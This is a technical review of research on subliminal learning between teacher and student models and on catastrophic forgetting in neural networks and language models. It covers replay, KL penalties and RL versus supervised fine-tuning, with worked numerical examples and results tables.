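Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem about a single training step. Suppose the teacher and student start with the same weights, and the teacher takes one small step of gradient descent to learn a trait, changing its weights by Δ. The student then takes one small step to imitate the teacher's output on some input, which can be unrelated to the trait.

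Let J be the table of output gradients for that input, with one row per output. The teacher's step changed its outputs by about JΔ. Because the two networks were identical before that step, JΔ is also the difference between the student's outputs and the teacher's. With a squared-error loss and a learning rate of η, the student's step and its overlap with the teacher's are

```
student's step ≈ η Jᵀ(JΔ)
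student's step · Δ ≈ η |JΔ|²
```

The overlap is a squared length, so it cannot be negative. To first order, the student therefore never moves away from the teacher's trait, and it moves closer whenever the teacher's step changed the outputs the student is trained to match.

For example, suppose a network has three weights and the teacher's step changes them by (0.3, −0.1, 0.2). On an unrelated input, the gradient of the network's single output is (1, 1, 0), so the teacher's output rises by 0.2. With a learning rate of 0.5, the student's step is 0.5 × 0.2 × (1, 1, 0), or (0.1, 0.1, 0). The student's second weight moves in the opposite direction to the teacher's and its third does not move, but the dot product of the two steps is still positive, at 0.02. If the teacher used plain gradient descent with a learning rate of 1, the student's step reduces the loss on the teacher's task by about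 0.02.

If the student and teacher started from different weights, their outputs would differ for many reasons besides the trait, and their gradients would differ too. The student would still learn to imitate the teacher's outputs, but this would no longer guarantee that it moved toward the trait.

The theorem covers only one step. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) explains that later steps can stop aligning with the teacher's change if the gradients shift or the teacher has moved far from the shared starting point.

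### Small overlaps that add up

Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, tested what a student network learns from a teacher over many training steps. Both networks classified handwritten digits and had ten outputs for the digits plus three extra outputs with no assigned meaning. The teacher was trained to classify digits using only the ten digit outputs. The student started from the same initial weights as the teacher and was trained only to match the teacher's three extra outputs on images of random noise. Although it never saw a digit during training, the student classified 55% of digits correctly on average over 100 runs, compared with 10% for guessing.

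The cosine between the student's training gradient and the gradient for classifying digits averaged 0.0075 and was positive on 78% of the steps. A single step hardly affects digit classification, but the effects add up because most steps push in the same direction. When Kitkana and Arora removed the part of each gradient that would have improved digit classification, digit accuracy fell to 10%, although the student matched the extra outputs as well as before.

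Li and colleagues confirmed in a similar experiment that the effect depends on shared starting weights. The student reached 75% accuracy when it started from the teacher's initial weights and 9.5% when it started from different ones. Freezing the layers that the two sets of outputs share also reduced accuracy to chance. This is the clearest evidence for accidental overlap, because random noise and meaningless outputs share no features with digits except through one network's particular weights.

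### What a list of numbers passes on

The theorem is less helpful for language models, because it guarantees only that the overlap is not negative, not that it is large enough to matter. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, found that plain gradient descent did not pass on the trait at all, while Adam did. A few weights had gradients so large that they obscured the signal in the plain updates, and Adam's rescaling reduced their influence.

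Transfer also depends on the fine-tuning method. Most of these experiments used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and learns a low-rank change to each matrix. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that transfer was strongest at intermediate ranks and disappeared when they trained all the weights directly. The table shows how often a Qwen student named wolves after learning from a teacher that favored wolves. Before fine-tuning, the student named them 8.9% of the time. Training used Qwen's standard opening instruction, and testing used either the same instruction or none.

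| LoRA rank | Tested with the same instruction | Tested with no instruction |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0% | 11.4% |
| 8 | 20.8% | 12.9% |
| 32 | 50.4% | 12.9% |
| 128 | 37.1% | 10.8% |
| 256 | 22.0% | 10.7% |

A low-rank change can alter nearly every entry of a matrix, so the number of weights that change does not explain these differences. A tight limit on rank may force the model to imitate the numbers through a few broad directions that also affect its preferences, whereas full fine-tuning can find a more specific solution. It is unclear how far this applies to commercial models. Cloud and colleagues found subliminal learning in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models fine-tuned through OpenAI's service, but OpenAI does not disclose the details of its method.

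Blank and colleagues found that an instruction to love cats shifts the teacher's internal signals mainly in one direction, and that LoRA fine-tuning on numbers the teacher generated shifts the student's signals in nearly the same direction. When they removed this direction from the teacher while it generated the numbers, almost nothing transferred to the student. Resetting the learned direction in the finished student to its original value removed more than half of the effect.

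This combines both explanations. The direction affects the choice of animal because it represents a preference for cats, and it affects the choice of numbers through accidents of that model's weights. The student learns the direction from its effect on numbers and acquires the preference along with it. Students also learned random directions from their teachers, but these carried no recognizable trait. For four animals, including raccoons and frogs, adding the teacher's direction to the original model did not make it name the animal, and subliminal learning failed for all four.

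If the student learns a meaningful direction, related preferences should change too. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that students often become more likely to show the teacher's trait and to give answers related to it. Accidental links between preferences and numbers should explain why training on numbers rarely passes a trait between different models, since each model links the same preference to different numbers. Ordinary text may depend less on these accidental links, as *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* cites an experiment in which it carried a trait between models with different architectures.

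## Why the order of training data matters

A network trained on the same examples can end up recalling all of them well or only the latest, depending on their order. Interference is usually temporary if training soon returns to the old material, but it builds up if training continues on new material alone.

### The first demonstrations

In 1989, Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen trained a small network on 17 "ones" facts, the sums from 1 + 1 to 9 + 1 and from 1 + 2 to 1 + 9. Once it had learned them all, they switched to 17 "twos" facts, such as 2 + 5 and 7 + 2. Within five passes through the twos, accuracy on the ones fell from 100% to 20%. After about five more passes it was 1%, and after 15 it was zero. Both lists contained 1 + 2 and 2 + 1, with the same answers, but accuracy fell at first even on these sums.

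Their second experiment gave a network a memory test that psychologists had given to people in 1959. The participants learned a list that paired nonsense syllables with adjectives, such as "dax" with "regal", and then a second list that paired the same syllables with different adjectives. McClelland, McNaughton and O'Reilly (1995) report in *Why There Are Complementary Learning Systems in the Hippocampus and Neocortex* that people still recalled more than half of the first list after learning the second as well as they were going to, while the network lost practically all of the first list before it got any of the second right. This happened even though the network's input included a code for which list to use.

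Ratcliff (1990), in *Connectionist models of recognition memory*, found the same rapid forgetting in encoder networks, which learn to reproduce their input. These networks can model recognition because a close match between output and input suggests that the network was trained on the item. But as the networks learned more, they often became worse at distinguishing studied items from new ones, whereas people usually get better at this with more study.

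### Were the tests too harsh?

Robert French argued in the 1990s that forgetting and generalization have the same cause, a single set of shared weights. Two inputs interfere when they activate many of the same hidden units. He therefore changed the training rule so that each input strongly activated only a few units, and the networks forgot less. But reducing overlap also limits generalization because, as McClelland and colleagues explain, what a network learns about one thing carries over to another only if their internal patterns overlap. A network with no overlap at all would work much like a lookup table.

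Other researchers replied that the tests were unusually hard. The networks started from random weights, the word pairs were arbitrary, the second list contradicted the first, and the old items never reappeared. A 1993 workshop summary, *Catastrophic Interference in Connectionist Networks*, describes how Hetherington first trained a network on a large body of similar items and then taught it new ones in sequence. This earlier training removed the catastrophic interference, but Hetherington measured forgetting by how quickly the network relearned the old items, which is a more lenient test than checking whether it still gives the right answers.

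Earlier training should help most when new items follow rules the network has already learned, because its errors on them are then small and require only small weight changes. It helps less with arbitrary facts. Kaplan and colleagues trained extensively pretrained language models on invented places, and the models still lost accuracy on facts they had learned earlier.

### How interleaving repairs the damage

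McClelland and colleagues proposed interleaving, which means mixing new examples with continued practice on old ones. They tested it on a network that had learned facts about eight plants and animals, including two birds and two fish. The new facts were that a penguin is a bird that can swim but cannot fly.

When trained on the penguin alone, the network learned quickly but began to treat all the animals, and to a lesser extent the plants, as swimmers that cannot fly. Its answers about fish improved slightly, but its answers about birds became much worse. When the penguin was mixed in with the old examples at the same learning rate, the network needed more presentations of the penguin but learned the facts with hardly any interference.

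A linear memory with two associations shows why order matters. Its cues, A and B, have keys of length 1 with an overlap of 0.6, and the correct outputs are 1 for A and −1 for B. The memory has already learned A, so the overlap makes it output 0.6 for B. Each training step corrects half of the error on one association and moves the other output 60% as far in the same direction.

| Step | Answer to A, training on B only | Answer to B, training on B only | Alternating: trained on | Answer to A, alternating | Answer to B, alternating |
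|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1.00 | 0.60 | – | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| 1 | 0.52 | −0.20 | B | 0.52 | −0.20 |
| 2 | 0.28 | −0.60 | A | 0.76 | −0.06 |
| 3 | 0.16 | −0.80 | B | 0.48 | −0.53 |
| 4 | 0.10 | −0.90 | A | 0.74 | −0.37 |
| 5 | 0.07 | −0.95 | B | 0.55 | −0.69 |
| 6 | 0.06 | −0.98 | A | 0.77 | −0.55 |
| 20 | 0.04 | −1.00 | A | 0.96 | −0.94 |

Training on B alone reduces the answer to A from 1 to almost zero. Half of this drop happens in the first step, when the error on B is largest, which may help explain why McCloskey and Cohen's network lost its first list so early. When training alternates between A and B, each step on one still partly undoes the progress on the other. But the errors get smaller with each round, so each step does less harm, and the weights approach values that give the right answers to both.

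This works only if some set of weights gives both answers. If A and B had identical keys, no weights could do this, and alternating between them would make their shared answer swing between about 0.33 and −0.33.

Smaller steps reduce the size of the temporary losses. If each step corrects a tenth of the error instead of half, the answer to A never falls below 0.60. One general reason McClelland and colleagues give for small steps is that the gradient predicts the effect of changing each weight while the others stay the same, so large simultaneous changes can undermine one another.

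The other is that a single example is a poor guide to everything the network has to learn. They illustrate this with a weight that estimates an average by moving a fixed fraction of the way toward each new observation. If the fraction is 1, the latest observation replaces everything before it. If it is 0.01, an observation from 100 steps ago still counts 37% as much as the latest one, so the estimate reflects many observations.

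### What happens to a fact during pretraining

Pretraining shuffles its documents, so each batch mixes many subjects and most subjects recur throughout training. This mixing protects rare facts less than common ones, because almost every batch repairs the damage other updates do to a common fact, while a rare fact may go thousands of steps without repair.

Chang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, measured this by continuing the pretraining of OLMo, an open language model. OLMo's developers had published its intermediate versions and the exact order of its training data. The researchers wrote 120 passages about invented subjects, such as a government of Mars, and inserted them into ordinary batches of 2,048 sequences, or about 4 million tokens. The model saw 40 passages once, 40 in ten identical copies, and 40 in ten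 different wordings, with 100 steps between exposures. After every step, they measured the log probability the model assigned to the missing words in sentences based on the passages.

Each exposure clearly raised the log probability, which peaked several steps later because of the optimizer's momentum. It then fell until the next exposure, but part of the gain usually remained, so the gains added up. The first exposure had the largest effect. The version with 7 billion parameters gained more per exposure than the one with 1 billion, but versions with more pretraining did not gain more than those with less.

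After the last exposure, the share of the total gain that remained fell roughly in a straight line against the logarithm of the number of steps:

```
share of gain lost between steps t₁ and t₂ ≈ a × log₁₀(t₂ / t₁)
```

For exact sentences from the identical copies, a was 0.25 in the 7-billion-parameter model after 500 billion tokens of pretraining. The model lost about 25% of the original gain between steps 10 and 100, and another 25% between steps 100 and 1,000, so forgetting was fast at first and then much slower. Forgetting was also slower in the latest version of the model, but only because the learning rate was lower by then. The difference disappeared when Chang and colleagues gave all versions the same learning rate.

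### Repetition and batch size

Identical copies raised the log probability more than paraphrases did, even for reworded test sentences, but most of these gains faded faster. A thousand steps after the injections ended, the two methods had reached similar levels. Paraphrases also nearly removed the gap between recalling a sentence word for word and recognizing the same fact in other words. Chang and colleagues suggest that this is one reason removing duplicates from pretraining data helps. The difference in the rate of forgetting is modest, though, and it reverses only for the most heavily trained model on questions that combine several facts.

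They also reduced the batch from 2,048 sequences to 128. Extending the fitted line to zero gives a rough estimate of how long the model retains a fact that doesn't appear again in training. For exact sentences the model had seen in identical copies, this was about 105 billion tokens with the large batch and 2.8 billion with the small one, a 37-fold difference.

Much of this difference comes from the number of updates. The small batch has a sixteenth as many tokens, so the model takes 16 times as many steps to read the same text. The lifetimes are about 25,000 and 10,800 steps, only a 2.3-fold difference. The remainder could reflect noisier gradients, because Chang and colleagues did not lower the learning rate for the smaller batch. These lifetimes are also long extrapolations, since the team followed the large-batch model for only about 1,500 steps, or 6 billion tokens, after the last exposure.

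If a model loses everything it gained from one exposure to a fact before the fact appears again, the gains can't accumulate. Chang and colleagues call the longest interval that still allows learning the "learnability threshold" and suggest that it explains why language models learn so few rare facts. This is plausible, but they did not test facts at intervals near the threshold. Training on one fact can also help preserve related ones, so the threshold should vary from fact to fact.

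In *Train Once, Answer All*, Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) ran ten experiments at once while training a 1.5-billion-parameter model from scratch for 100,000 steps. In one, a program checked every 1,000 steps how much probability the model assigned to some invented facts, then adjusted how often they appeared in the upcoming data. This kept the probability close to a rising target, although it ended at 0.05 instead of the intended 0.08. The finished model answered 25% of questions about the facts correctly.

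Another of the ten experiments added benchmark questions and their answers to the training data. Four copies of a question, spread over the run, raised accuracy by only about one percentage point, while 144 copies raised it by 19 points. Bordt and Pawelczyk also found that the model predicted ordinary batches much better immediately after training on them, but later lost much of this gain. Hidden noise patterns attached to some of the texts were easier to detect in the model if they had appeared late in training. Even when pretraining data is shuffled, therefore, the most recent data leaves a stronger trace in the final model.

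### Recovery before the next exposure

A network can stop forgetting old material before it sees that material again. In *Reawakening knowledge*, Yang, Jones and colleagues (2024) trained a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model on 100 news articles in a fixed order. The model took ten steps of plain gradient descent on each article before moving to the next, and went through the whole sequence five times.

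In the second round, the loss on the first article rose as expected until about the 60th article, then began to fall. By the time the first article returned, the model had recovered more than half of what it had forgotten since last training on it. Yang and colleagues call this anticipatory recovery. It occurred for the other articles too, but disappeared when the researchers shuffled the order in every round. The model never saw two articles together, so it could not have learned the order by reading one after another.

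When a network trains on articles in a repeating order, its loss on an article can fall before that article comes up again. One proposed explanation is that articles next to each other in the cycle come to have similar internal representations. A toy model illustrates this. It has a fast part, which adapts completely to the current item, and a slow part, which determines how the model represents each item. When training moves to the next item, the fast part still fits the previous one, so the slow part moves the new item's representation a little toward the previous item's. Over several rounds, the representations form a circle in the order of training. As the cycle nears its end, the fast part comes close to the settings that suit the first item, and the loss on that item falls.

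Measurements on the language models fit this account. The weights of the output layer traced a spiral, with one turn per round. Training on an article helped the one before it nearly as much as the one after it, which matches the symmetry of the tangent kernel. This suggests that the effect comes from similarity between neighbors rather than a learned prediction of what comes next.

Anticipatory recovery was weak in a model with 160 million parameters and much stronger from 410 million upward. It also appeared in image networks and in language models that started from random weights. Taking more steps on each article strengthened it, while a single step at the usual learning rate produced little. It is therefore unlikely to matter much in ordinary pretraining, which shuffles documents and takes one step per batch. But it does show that when loss on some material rises during training on other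 material, the rise may be partly reversible without retraining on the original, provided the later material has become linked to it.

### Replay after pretraining

Fine-tuning usually ends the interleaving, because it trains the model on a narrow set of new examples. Replay restores it by mixing old training data, or a substitute for it, into the new training. Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, studied when replay works, using this loss:

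```
total loss = loss on new data + λ × loss on replay data
```

λ sets how strongly the replay data counts. Marek and colleagues compared two kinds of replay loss. The usual next-token loss rewards the model for predicting the replayed text. The other is the KL divergence between the original model's probabilities and the current model's, which penalizes any change in the predictions on that text, whether or not the original predictions were right.

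Developers often have no access to a model's original training data, so Marek and colleagues also had a frozen copy of the model generate the replay text. Robins used a similar method in 1995, feeding random inputs to a small network, recording its outputs, and replaying these pairs in place of the original data. Language models are better suited to this because they learn to produce text that resembles their training data.

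In a first test, a model with 2 million parameters learned four tasks in turn: adding numbers, reversing digits, sorting digits, and addition modulo 1,000. With ordinary training, learning each new task made the model forget the earlier ones. When the model also trained on examples of the old tasks that it had generated itself, it forgot none of those tasks.

In one experiment, a model with 205 million parameters was pretrained on 30 billion tokens of general text and then fine-tuned on 10 million tokens of mathematical text. Ordinary fine-tuning improved its predictions on mathematics but worsened those on general text. With LoRA, a low-rank method, the model learned less and forgot more than with ordinary fine-tuning. It forgot least with a KL penalty, which worked as well with generated text as with the original data. Next-token replay was only slightly worse than the KL penalty.

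### When the replay text differs from the original data

The choice of replay loss mattered more in a test on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a model trained to follow instructions. Marek and colleagues fine-tuned it on about 200,000 examples of Verilog, a language for describing computer chips, and measured forgetting on three tests of science and general knowledge. Because the model's original training data is not public, they generated a substitute by giving the model only the marker that opens a text. It produced passages that looked like scientific articles, stories and program code. They also tried the public pretraining data of another model, OLMo 3.

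The KL penalty nearly eliminated forgetting with either substitute. Next-token replay of the OLMo data caused more forgetting than no replay. Marek and colleagues suggest that this replay made the model learn a second new kind of text on top of Verilog, whereas the KL penalty only trains the model to keep its old predictions.

For text that the original model generated, next-token replay and the KL penalty have the same gradient on average. Suppose the original model gives Paris 90%, Lyon 8% and Astana 2%. Next-token replay uses one sampled word at a time, so it occasionally trains the model on "Astana" as if it were the only right answer. The KL penalty uses all three probabilities every time, so its gradient is less noisy, which matters when the replay batch is small.

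At the start of fine-tuning, the KL penalty has no effect because the current model is identical to the original, so the penalty's gradient is zero. It pulls the model back only after the predictions have changed. Like practice on A in the two-association example, it repairs damage after a training step has caused it.

### How much replay is enough

Marek and colleagues usually processed one replay sequence for every four new ones. Much less may be enough. Bethune, Grangier and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection*, fine-tuned models with 41 million to 1.27 billion parameters on twelve kinds of text, with between zero and 5% of pretraining data mixed in. They concluded that 1% prevents forgetting, with little effect on how well the model learns the new text. They fitted this formula to the results:

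```
rise in pretraining loss ≈ A × D^β / ((1 + B p) × N)^α + E
```

D is the number of unique fine-tuning tokens, N is the number of weights, and p is the share of pretraining data in the mix. The other letters are constants that depend on the kind of text. More fine-tuning data increases forgetting, and a larger model reduces it. In the formula, replaying pretraining data has the same effect as making the model larger. For scientific articles, B is 544, so a mix with 1% pretraining data has the same effect as a model 6.4 times the size.

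With 30 million tokens of such articles, the formula predicts the following:

| Model size | Rise in loss without replay | Rise in loss with 1% replay |
|---|---|---|
| 41 million weights | 0.68 | 0.22 |
| 1.27 billion weights | 0.11 | 0.07 |

"Prevents" is therefore too strong for the smallest model, and the benefit also varies with the text. By the same formula, 1% of replay roughly halves the part of the loss that it can affect for Wikipedia articles, but reduces it to less than a twentieth for a set of mathematics problems that differs greatly from the pretraining data. Bethune and colleagues also used a low learning rate and evaluated each model when it best predicted new examples of the fine-tuning text. Training for longer or at a higher learning rate might require more replay.

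Such a small share of replayed examples can help because the pull toward the old answers grows as the model drifts from them, while the new examples change the model less as it learns them. Replay also allows faster training. Marek and colleagues found that lowering the learning rate reduces forgetting but requires proportionally more steps. With replay, the model could use a high learning rate and reach the same loss on the new text sooner, without the forgetting that a high rate usually causes.

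### When replay fails

Replay cannot make a network fit both the old and the new material if the network is too small for both. Marek and colleagues pretrained a model with 6 million parameters mostly on English and then fine-tuned it on Spanish. After about 20 tokens of pretraining per parameter, the model could improve its Spanish without getting worse at English. After 17,000 tokens per parameter, every gain in Spanish made its English worse. A strong KL penalty protected the English but kept the model from reaching the target loss on Spanish, while a weak one let it reach the target but with severe forgetting.

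Developers train some small models on up to 60,000 tokens per parameter because small models are cheap to run. Replay may protect these models less well than larger ones with similar performance. However, the direct evidence comes from very small networks. Most of the experiments used models with at most 46 million parameters and a single new task. The estimates of spare capacity were based on model size and training length, not on measurements of how much information the weights held.

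## What language models forget when trained further

A language model can score the same on a test before and after fine-tuning even if it now misses many questions it used to answer correctly, because gains on other questions offset the losses. Researchers studying forgetting therefore have to compare answers question by question.

### Counting lost answers

In *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025) compared nearly 30 models with the versions they started from, using the same questions from 12 multiple-choice benchmarks. They counted it as forgetting when the earlier version answered a question correctly and the later one did not, and as backward transfer, meaning an improvement on old material, when the reverse happened. They didn't simply average the two because knowing one US president does not make up for forgetting another.

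Counting every answer that changes from right to wrong overstates forgetting, because some of the right answers were lucky guesses. Suppose a model answers 700 of 1,000 four-option questions correctly both before and after training, but 80 right answers become wrong and 80 wrong ones become right. If the model guesses at random whenever it does not know the answer, its 300 wrong answers imply about 400 guesses, of which about 100 were right by luck. Harmon and colleagues assume that lucky answers turn wrong at the model's overall error rate, here 30%, so they would subtract 30 from the 80 losses and report 50 forgotten answers, or 5% of the questions.

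This correction is probably too small. If the model still doesn't know the same 400 answers after training and guesses again, 75 of the 100 lucky answers will become wrong, not 30. Chance would then explain nearly all of the 80 losses. Real models seem to guess more consistently. INTELLECT-2, a 32-billion-parameter model that RL training hardly changed, lost 1.3% of answers by the corrected count and gained 1.4%. Fresh random guesses would have produced losses and gains of about 3% each. Even so, a difference of one or two percentage points between models means little.

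The table shows the corrected results for some of the models, as percentages of all questions.

| Further training | Model and size | Answers lost | Answers gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction tuning | Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 8.5% | 10.5% |
| Instruction tuning | Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 6.7% | 8.2% |
| More pretraining, on code | Qwen2.5-Coder, 3 billion | 6.8% | 5.1% |
| More pretraining, on code | Qwen2.5-Coder, 32 billion | 6.4% | 5.1% |
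| More pretraining, on math | Qwen2.5-Math, 7 billion | 12.9% | 6.3% |
| Reasoning, from a pretrained model | R1-Distill-Qwen, 32 billion | 6.0% | 10.0% |
| Reasoning, few examples | s1.1, 7 billion | 7.7% | 9.1% |
| Reasoning, few examples | s1.1, 32 billion | 3.9% | 6.2% |
| Reasoning, many examples | OpenThinker3, 7 billion | 8.4% | 9.7% |
| Reasoning, many examples of code | Nemotron Code Reasoning, 7 billion | 17.7% | 6.7% |
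| Many examples of math | OpenMath2, 8 billion | 28.8% | 4.2% |

Most of these models gained at least about as many answers as they lost. Models lost the most after large amounts of narrow training. OpenMath2 lost 28.8% of the answers, and its starting model had answered only about 54.5% correctly.

Gains and losses in correct answers also occurred mostly in different subjects. After instruction tuning, which teaches a pretrained model to follow requests, the largest Qwen model showed gains of 15.9% and losses of 4.5% in math. On a small group of questions about sports and films, it showed gains of 3.0% and losses of 15.2%.

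Some of the losses are failures to answer in the required format. Harmon and colleagues found that models trained on code sometimes put the answer inside a Python program, or gave a number when the test asked for a letter. The apparent forgetting was much larger when they tested the coding models in the table without worked examples of the format.

### Reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning

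Harmon and colleagues grouped RL and supervised fine-tuning together because they produced similar patterns. But the published models also differ in data, starting point and length of training, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of the training method.

To isolate it, Shenfeld and colleagues trained a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters on math, chemistry or the use of software tools. For each subject, they used the same questions for RL and supervised fine-tuning. The RL reward depended only on whether the answer was correct, with no penalty for moving away from the original model. In the supervised runs on math and chemistry, the model learned from answers written by DeepSeek R1 and GPT-4o.

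How much a model forgets depends on settings such as the learning rate, so Shenfeld and colleagues trained dozens of models with each method and compared the best combinations of new and old skills each method achieved. They measured the old skills on six unrelated benchmarks, including tests of common sense, general knowledge and programming.

With RL, accuracy on the new task rose while scores on old tasks stayed nearly the same. Supervised fine-tuning reached the same new accuracy only by losing old skills, and in math even a small gain came with a considerable loss of those skills. Likewise, a robot-control model that had learned to pick up a can was better at opening and closing drawers if it had learned by RL than if it had learned by supervised fine-tuning.

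### What predicts the loss

Finding the cause required hundreds of complete training runs, too many to do with a language model, so Shenfeld and colleagues used a three-layer network. It first learned to classify pictures of clothing and handwritten digits, and then trained on the digits alone. For the digits, the network only had to get the parity right, so any even label was correct for a picture of a 4. Many different sets of output probabilities solve this task perfectly, just as many differently worded answers can solve a math problem. They measured forgetting by the drop in accuracy on clothing.

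With about 500 trained networks per method, they tested how well various measures of change predicted this drop.

| Measure of change during fine-tuning | Variation in forgetting explained |
|---|---|
| KL divergence on the new task, from original to new probabilities | 96% |
| KL divergence on the new task, from new to original probabilities | 93% |
| Total variation, a simpler distance between probabilities | 80% |
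| Size of weight changes, weighted by importance for the old task | 58% |
| Spectral norm of weight changes (their strongest effect in any one direction) | 58% |
| Change in the hidden layers' outputs | 52–55% |
| Sum of absolute weight changes | 34% |

KL divergence appears twice because its value depends on the order of the two distributions. RL and supervised runs lay on the same curve, so the divergence predicted forgetting regardless of training method. It was computed using only digits, with no clothing data. In the language models, the same kind of curve explained 71% of the variation in forgetting, and noisy estimates of both divergence and forgetting accounted for some of the rest.

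The distance the weights moved poorly predicted how much a network forgot. Some networks changed a lot without forgetting, and others forgot after small changes. This fits Kaplan and colleagues' finding that penalizing weight changes did little to protect known facts. Moving weights back toward their earlier values does not reliably help either. When Harmon and colleagues averaged the weights of two fine-tuned Qwen models with those of earlier versions, performance got worse, severely in one case.

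The sparsity of RL's weight changes does not explain its advantage, since it disappeared in Shenfeld and colleagues' float32 runs without affecting performance.

### Why RL stays closer to the original model

RL trains a model on answers it already gives, so it mostly shifts probability among them. In the digit task, suppose the network, shown a 4, gives each of the five even labels 18% and each of the five odd labels 2%. RL rewards the even labels in proportion to how often the network outputs them, so it tends to end with 20% for each. The KL divergence of the new probabilities from the original ones is ln(1/0.9), or about 0.1.

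In one set of supervised runs, every even digit had the label 0. A network that learns this perfectly gives 0 a probability of 100% for every even digit, and the divergence is ln(1/0.18), or about 1.7. Both networks always get parity right, but the second network's divergence is 16 times as large.

Shenfeld and colleagues prove that a model that gives only correct answers has the smallest KL divergence from the original model when it keeps those answers in their original proportions. They also prove that RL converges to the closest correct solution, but only for a class of models that does not generally include neural networks. Both proofs use the divergence of the new probabilities from the original ones, which was the second-best predictor in the table.

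If keeping changes in the output small prevents forgetting, supervised fine-tuning with the right labels should do as well as RL. For every image, Shenfeld and colleagues calculated the probabilities closest to the original network's that would always give a correct answer, and drew training labels from them. The network trained on these "oracle" labels forgot less than the RL network. Supervised training on answers from an RL-trained model also matched RL's balance between learning and forgetting.

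RL also differs from supervised fine-tuning in making wrong answers less likely. In *Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Naturally Mitigates Forgetting in Continual Post-Training*, Lai, Zhao and colleagues (2025) studied models that process both images and text, and they too found that models forget less when trained with RL. According to Shenfeld and colleagues, Lai and Zhao's team attributes this to learning from wrong answers.

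Shenfeld and colleagues tested this explanation on the chemistry task. A form of RL that ignored wrong answers caused about as little forgetting as ordinary RL. A method that learned from fixed answers, including wrong ones from another model, gave results similar to supervised fine-tuning. The source of the answers therefore seems to matter more than the use of wrong ones. However, this evidence comes from a single task, and the method that learned from fixed answers also used a different loss function from RL.

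### Later challenges

Other experiments find a weaker link between KL divergence and forgetting. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) confirmed that RL changes a model's output less and causes less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning. But across all its models, methods and datasets, the correlation between divergence and forgetting was 0.52, so a straight line explains about 27% of the variation. Among the supervised runs, a larger divergence did not always go with more forgetting. Estimating the divergence from only 100 examples may have weakened the correlation.

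*Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) describes a case that contradicts the rule, in which an RL model kept more of its old skill than a supervised one despite a larger KL divergence. The RL model also preserved more of the attention heads (components of the attention layers) that the old task had relied on. Two models can therefore differ in how much they forget for reasons that are not visible in their outputs on the new task. Shenfeld and colleagues say they cannot explain how a large shift on the new task would damage old knowledge. Their best clue is that individual training steps that caused a larger divergence also tended to point more in the direction that raised the loss on clothing.

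Supervised fine-tuning does not always cause heavy forgetting. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), a Qwen model and a Gemma model were fine-tuned on answers from a larger Qwen model. The Gemma model lost skills across many more areas than the Qwen model, which outperformed the RL-trained models on GPQA-Diamond, a difficult science test outside its training data. The KL account can explain the difference between the two fine-tuned models, because a Qwen model probably already assigns fairly high probability to another Qwen model's answers, so training on them changes it less.

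*A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) analyzes a toy model that mixes an old and a new kind of output. Supervised training on new data alone drives the share of old output to zero, because old output does nothing to reduce the loss. RL with a KL penalty hardly disturbs the old output. But the RL target explicitly includes the old behavior, so the result illustrates how such a penalty protects old behavior. It doesn't explain why RL forgot less in Shenfeld and colleagues' experiments, which had no penalty.

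### Which answers disappear

In principle, the first-order rule can predict which old answers will disappear. To first order, a step on new examples raises the loss on an old question when the gradients of the two losses have a negative dot product. KL divergence on the new task cannot predict which answers will disappear because it gives one number for the whole model.

Yang, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Parameter Learning*, tested this on five Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. For each of four question sets, they trained the model on the questions it had answered wrongly, then retested it on the questions it had answered correctly. They also calculated the dot product between the gradient of each previously correct question and the gradient of the new training set. Among the questions with a negative dot product, they compared the one-third with the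 strongest conflict to the one-third with the weakest.

The 7-billion-parameter Qwen model forgot 36.0% of the answers in the strong-conflict group on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, but only 0.9% in the weak-conflict group. Across all 20 combinations of model and question set, the models forgot 1,738 answers in the strong-conflict groups and 111 in the weak-conflict groups. The prediction failed in one combination, a Llama model on medical questions, where the model forgot 12.6% and 11.1% of the answers in the two groups.

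This is strong evidence that the dot product identifies vulnerable answers, but it does not show that the direction of the gradients is the reason. The dot product also grows with the length of a gradient, and questions a model answers correctly but without confidence tend to have long gradients. The model may easily forget such answers no matter what it learns next. Comparing questions with equally long gradients would separate the two explanations.

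The dot product is a sum with one term for each weight, and these terms mostly cancel. For the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on MMLU, about half of the weights had positive terms, which supported the old answers and added up to +710. The rest had negative terms, which harmed the old answers and added up to −1,242. The damage comes from the difference, a net of −532.

Calculating a gradient for every old example takes a lot of computation, and a simpler statistical pattern can replace it. Jin and Ren (2024), in *Demystifying Language Model Forgetting with Low-rank Example Associations*, fine-tuned language models on many tasks, one at a time, and recorded in a table how much each task damaged each of many old examples. The table often had approximately low rank, meaning that a few patterns accounted for most of the damage. In the simplest case, rank one, the damage is the product of a fixed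 fragility for each old example and a fixed strength for each task. If a new task does twice as much damage as an earlier one to a handful of examples, it will then do twice as much to all the others.

The same old examples tend to be forgotten together. Jin and Ren used this to predict which old examples a new task would make a model forget, after measuring forgetting on only some of them. Their predictions were better than those of earlier methods, which used language models to learn how the meaning of a task relates to the meaning of old examples. Similarity of meaning is therefore not the best guide to what a model will forget. When Jin and Ren gave the examples most at risk more weight in replay, the models forgot less.

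### Damage to tokens missing from the new data

A large part of the forgetting can come from a single layer. In *A Deafening Silence*, Han, Song and Park (2026) trained English-language models on Korean text and measured how much the models' loss rose on English and code. They then repeated the training with one group of weights frozen at a time. If freezing a group reduced forgetting, changes to that group must have contributed to it.

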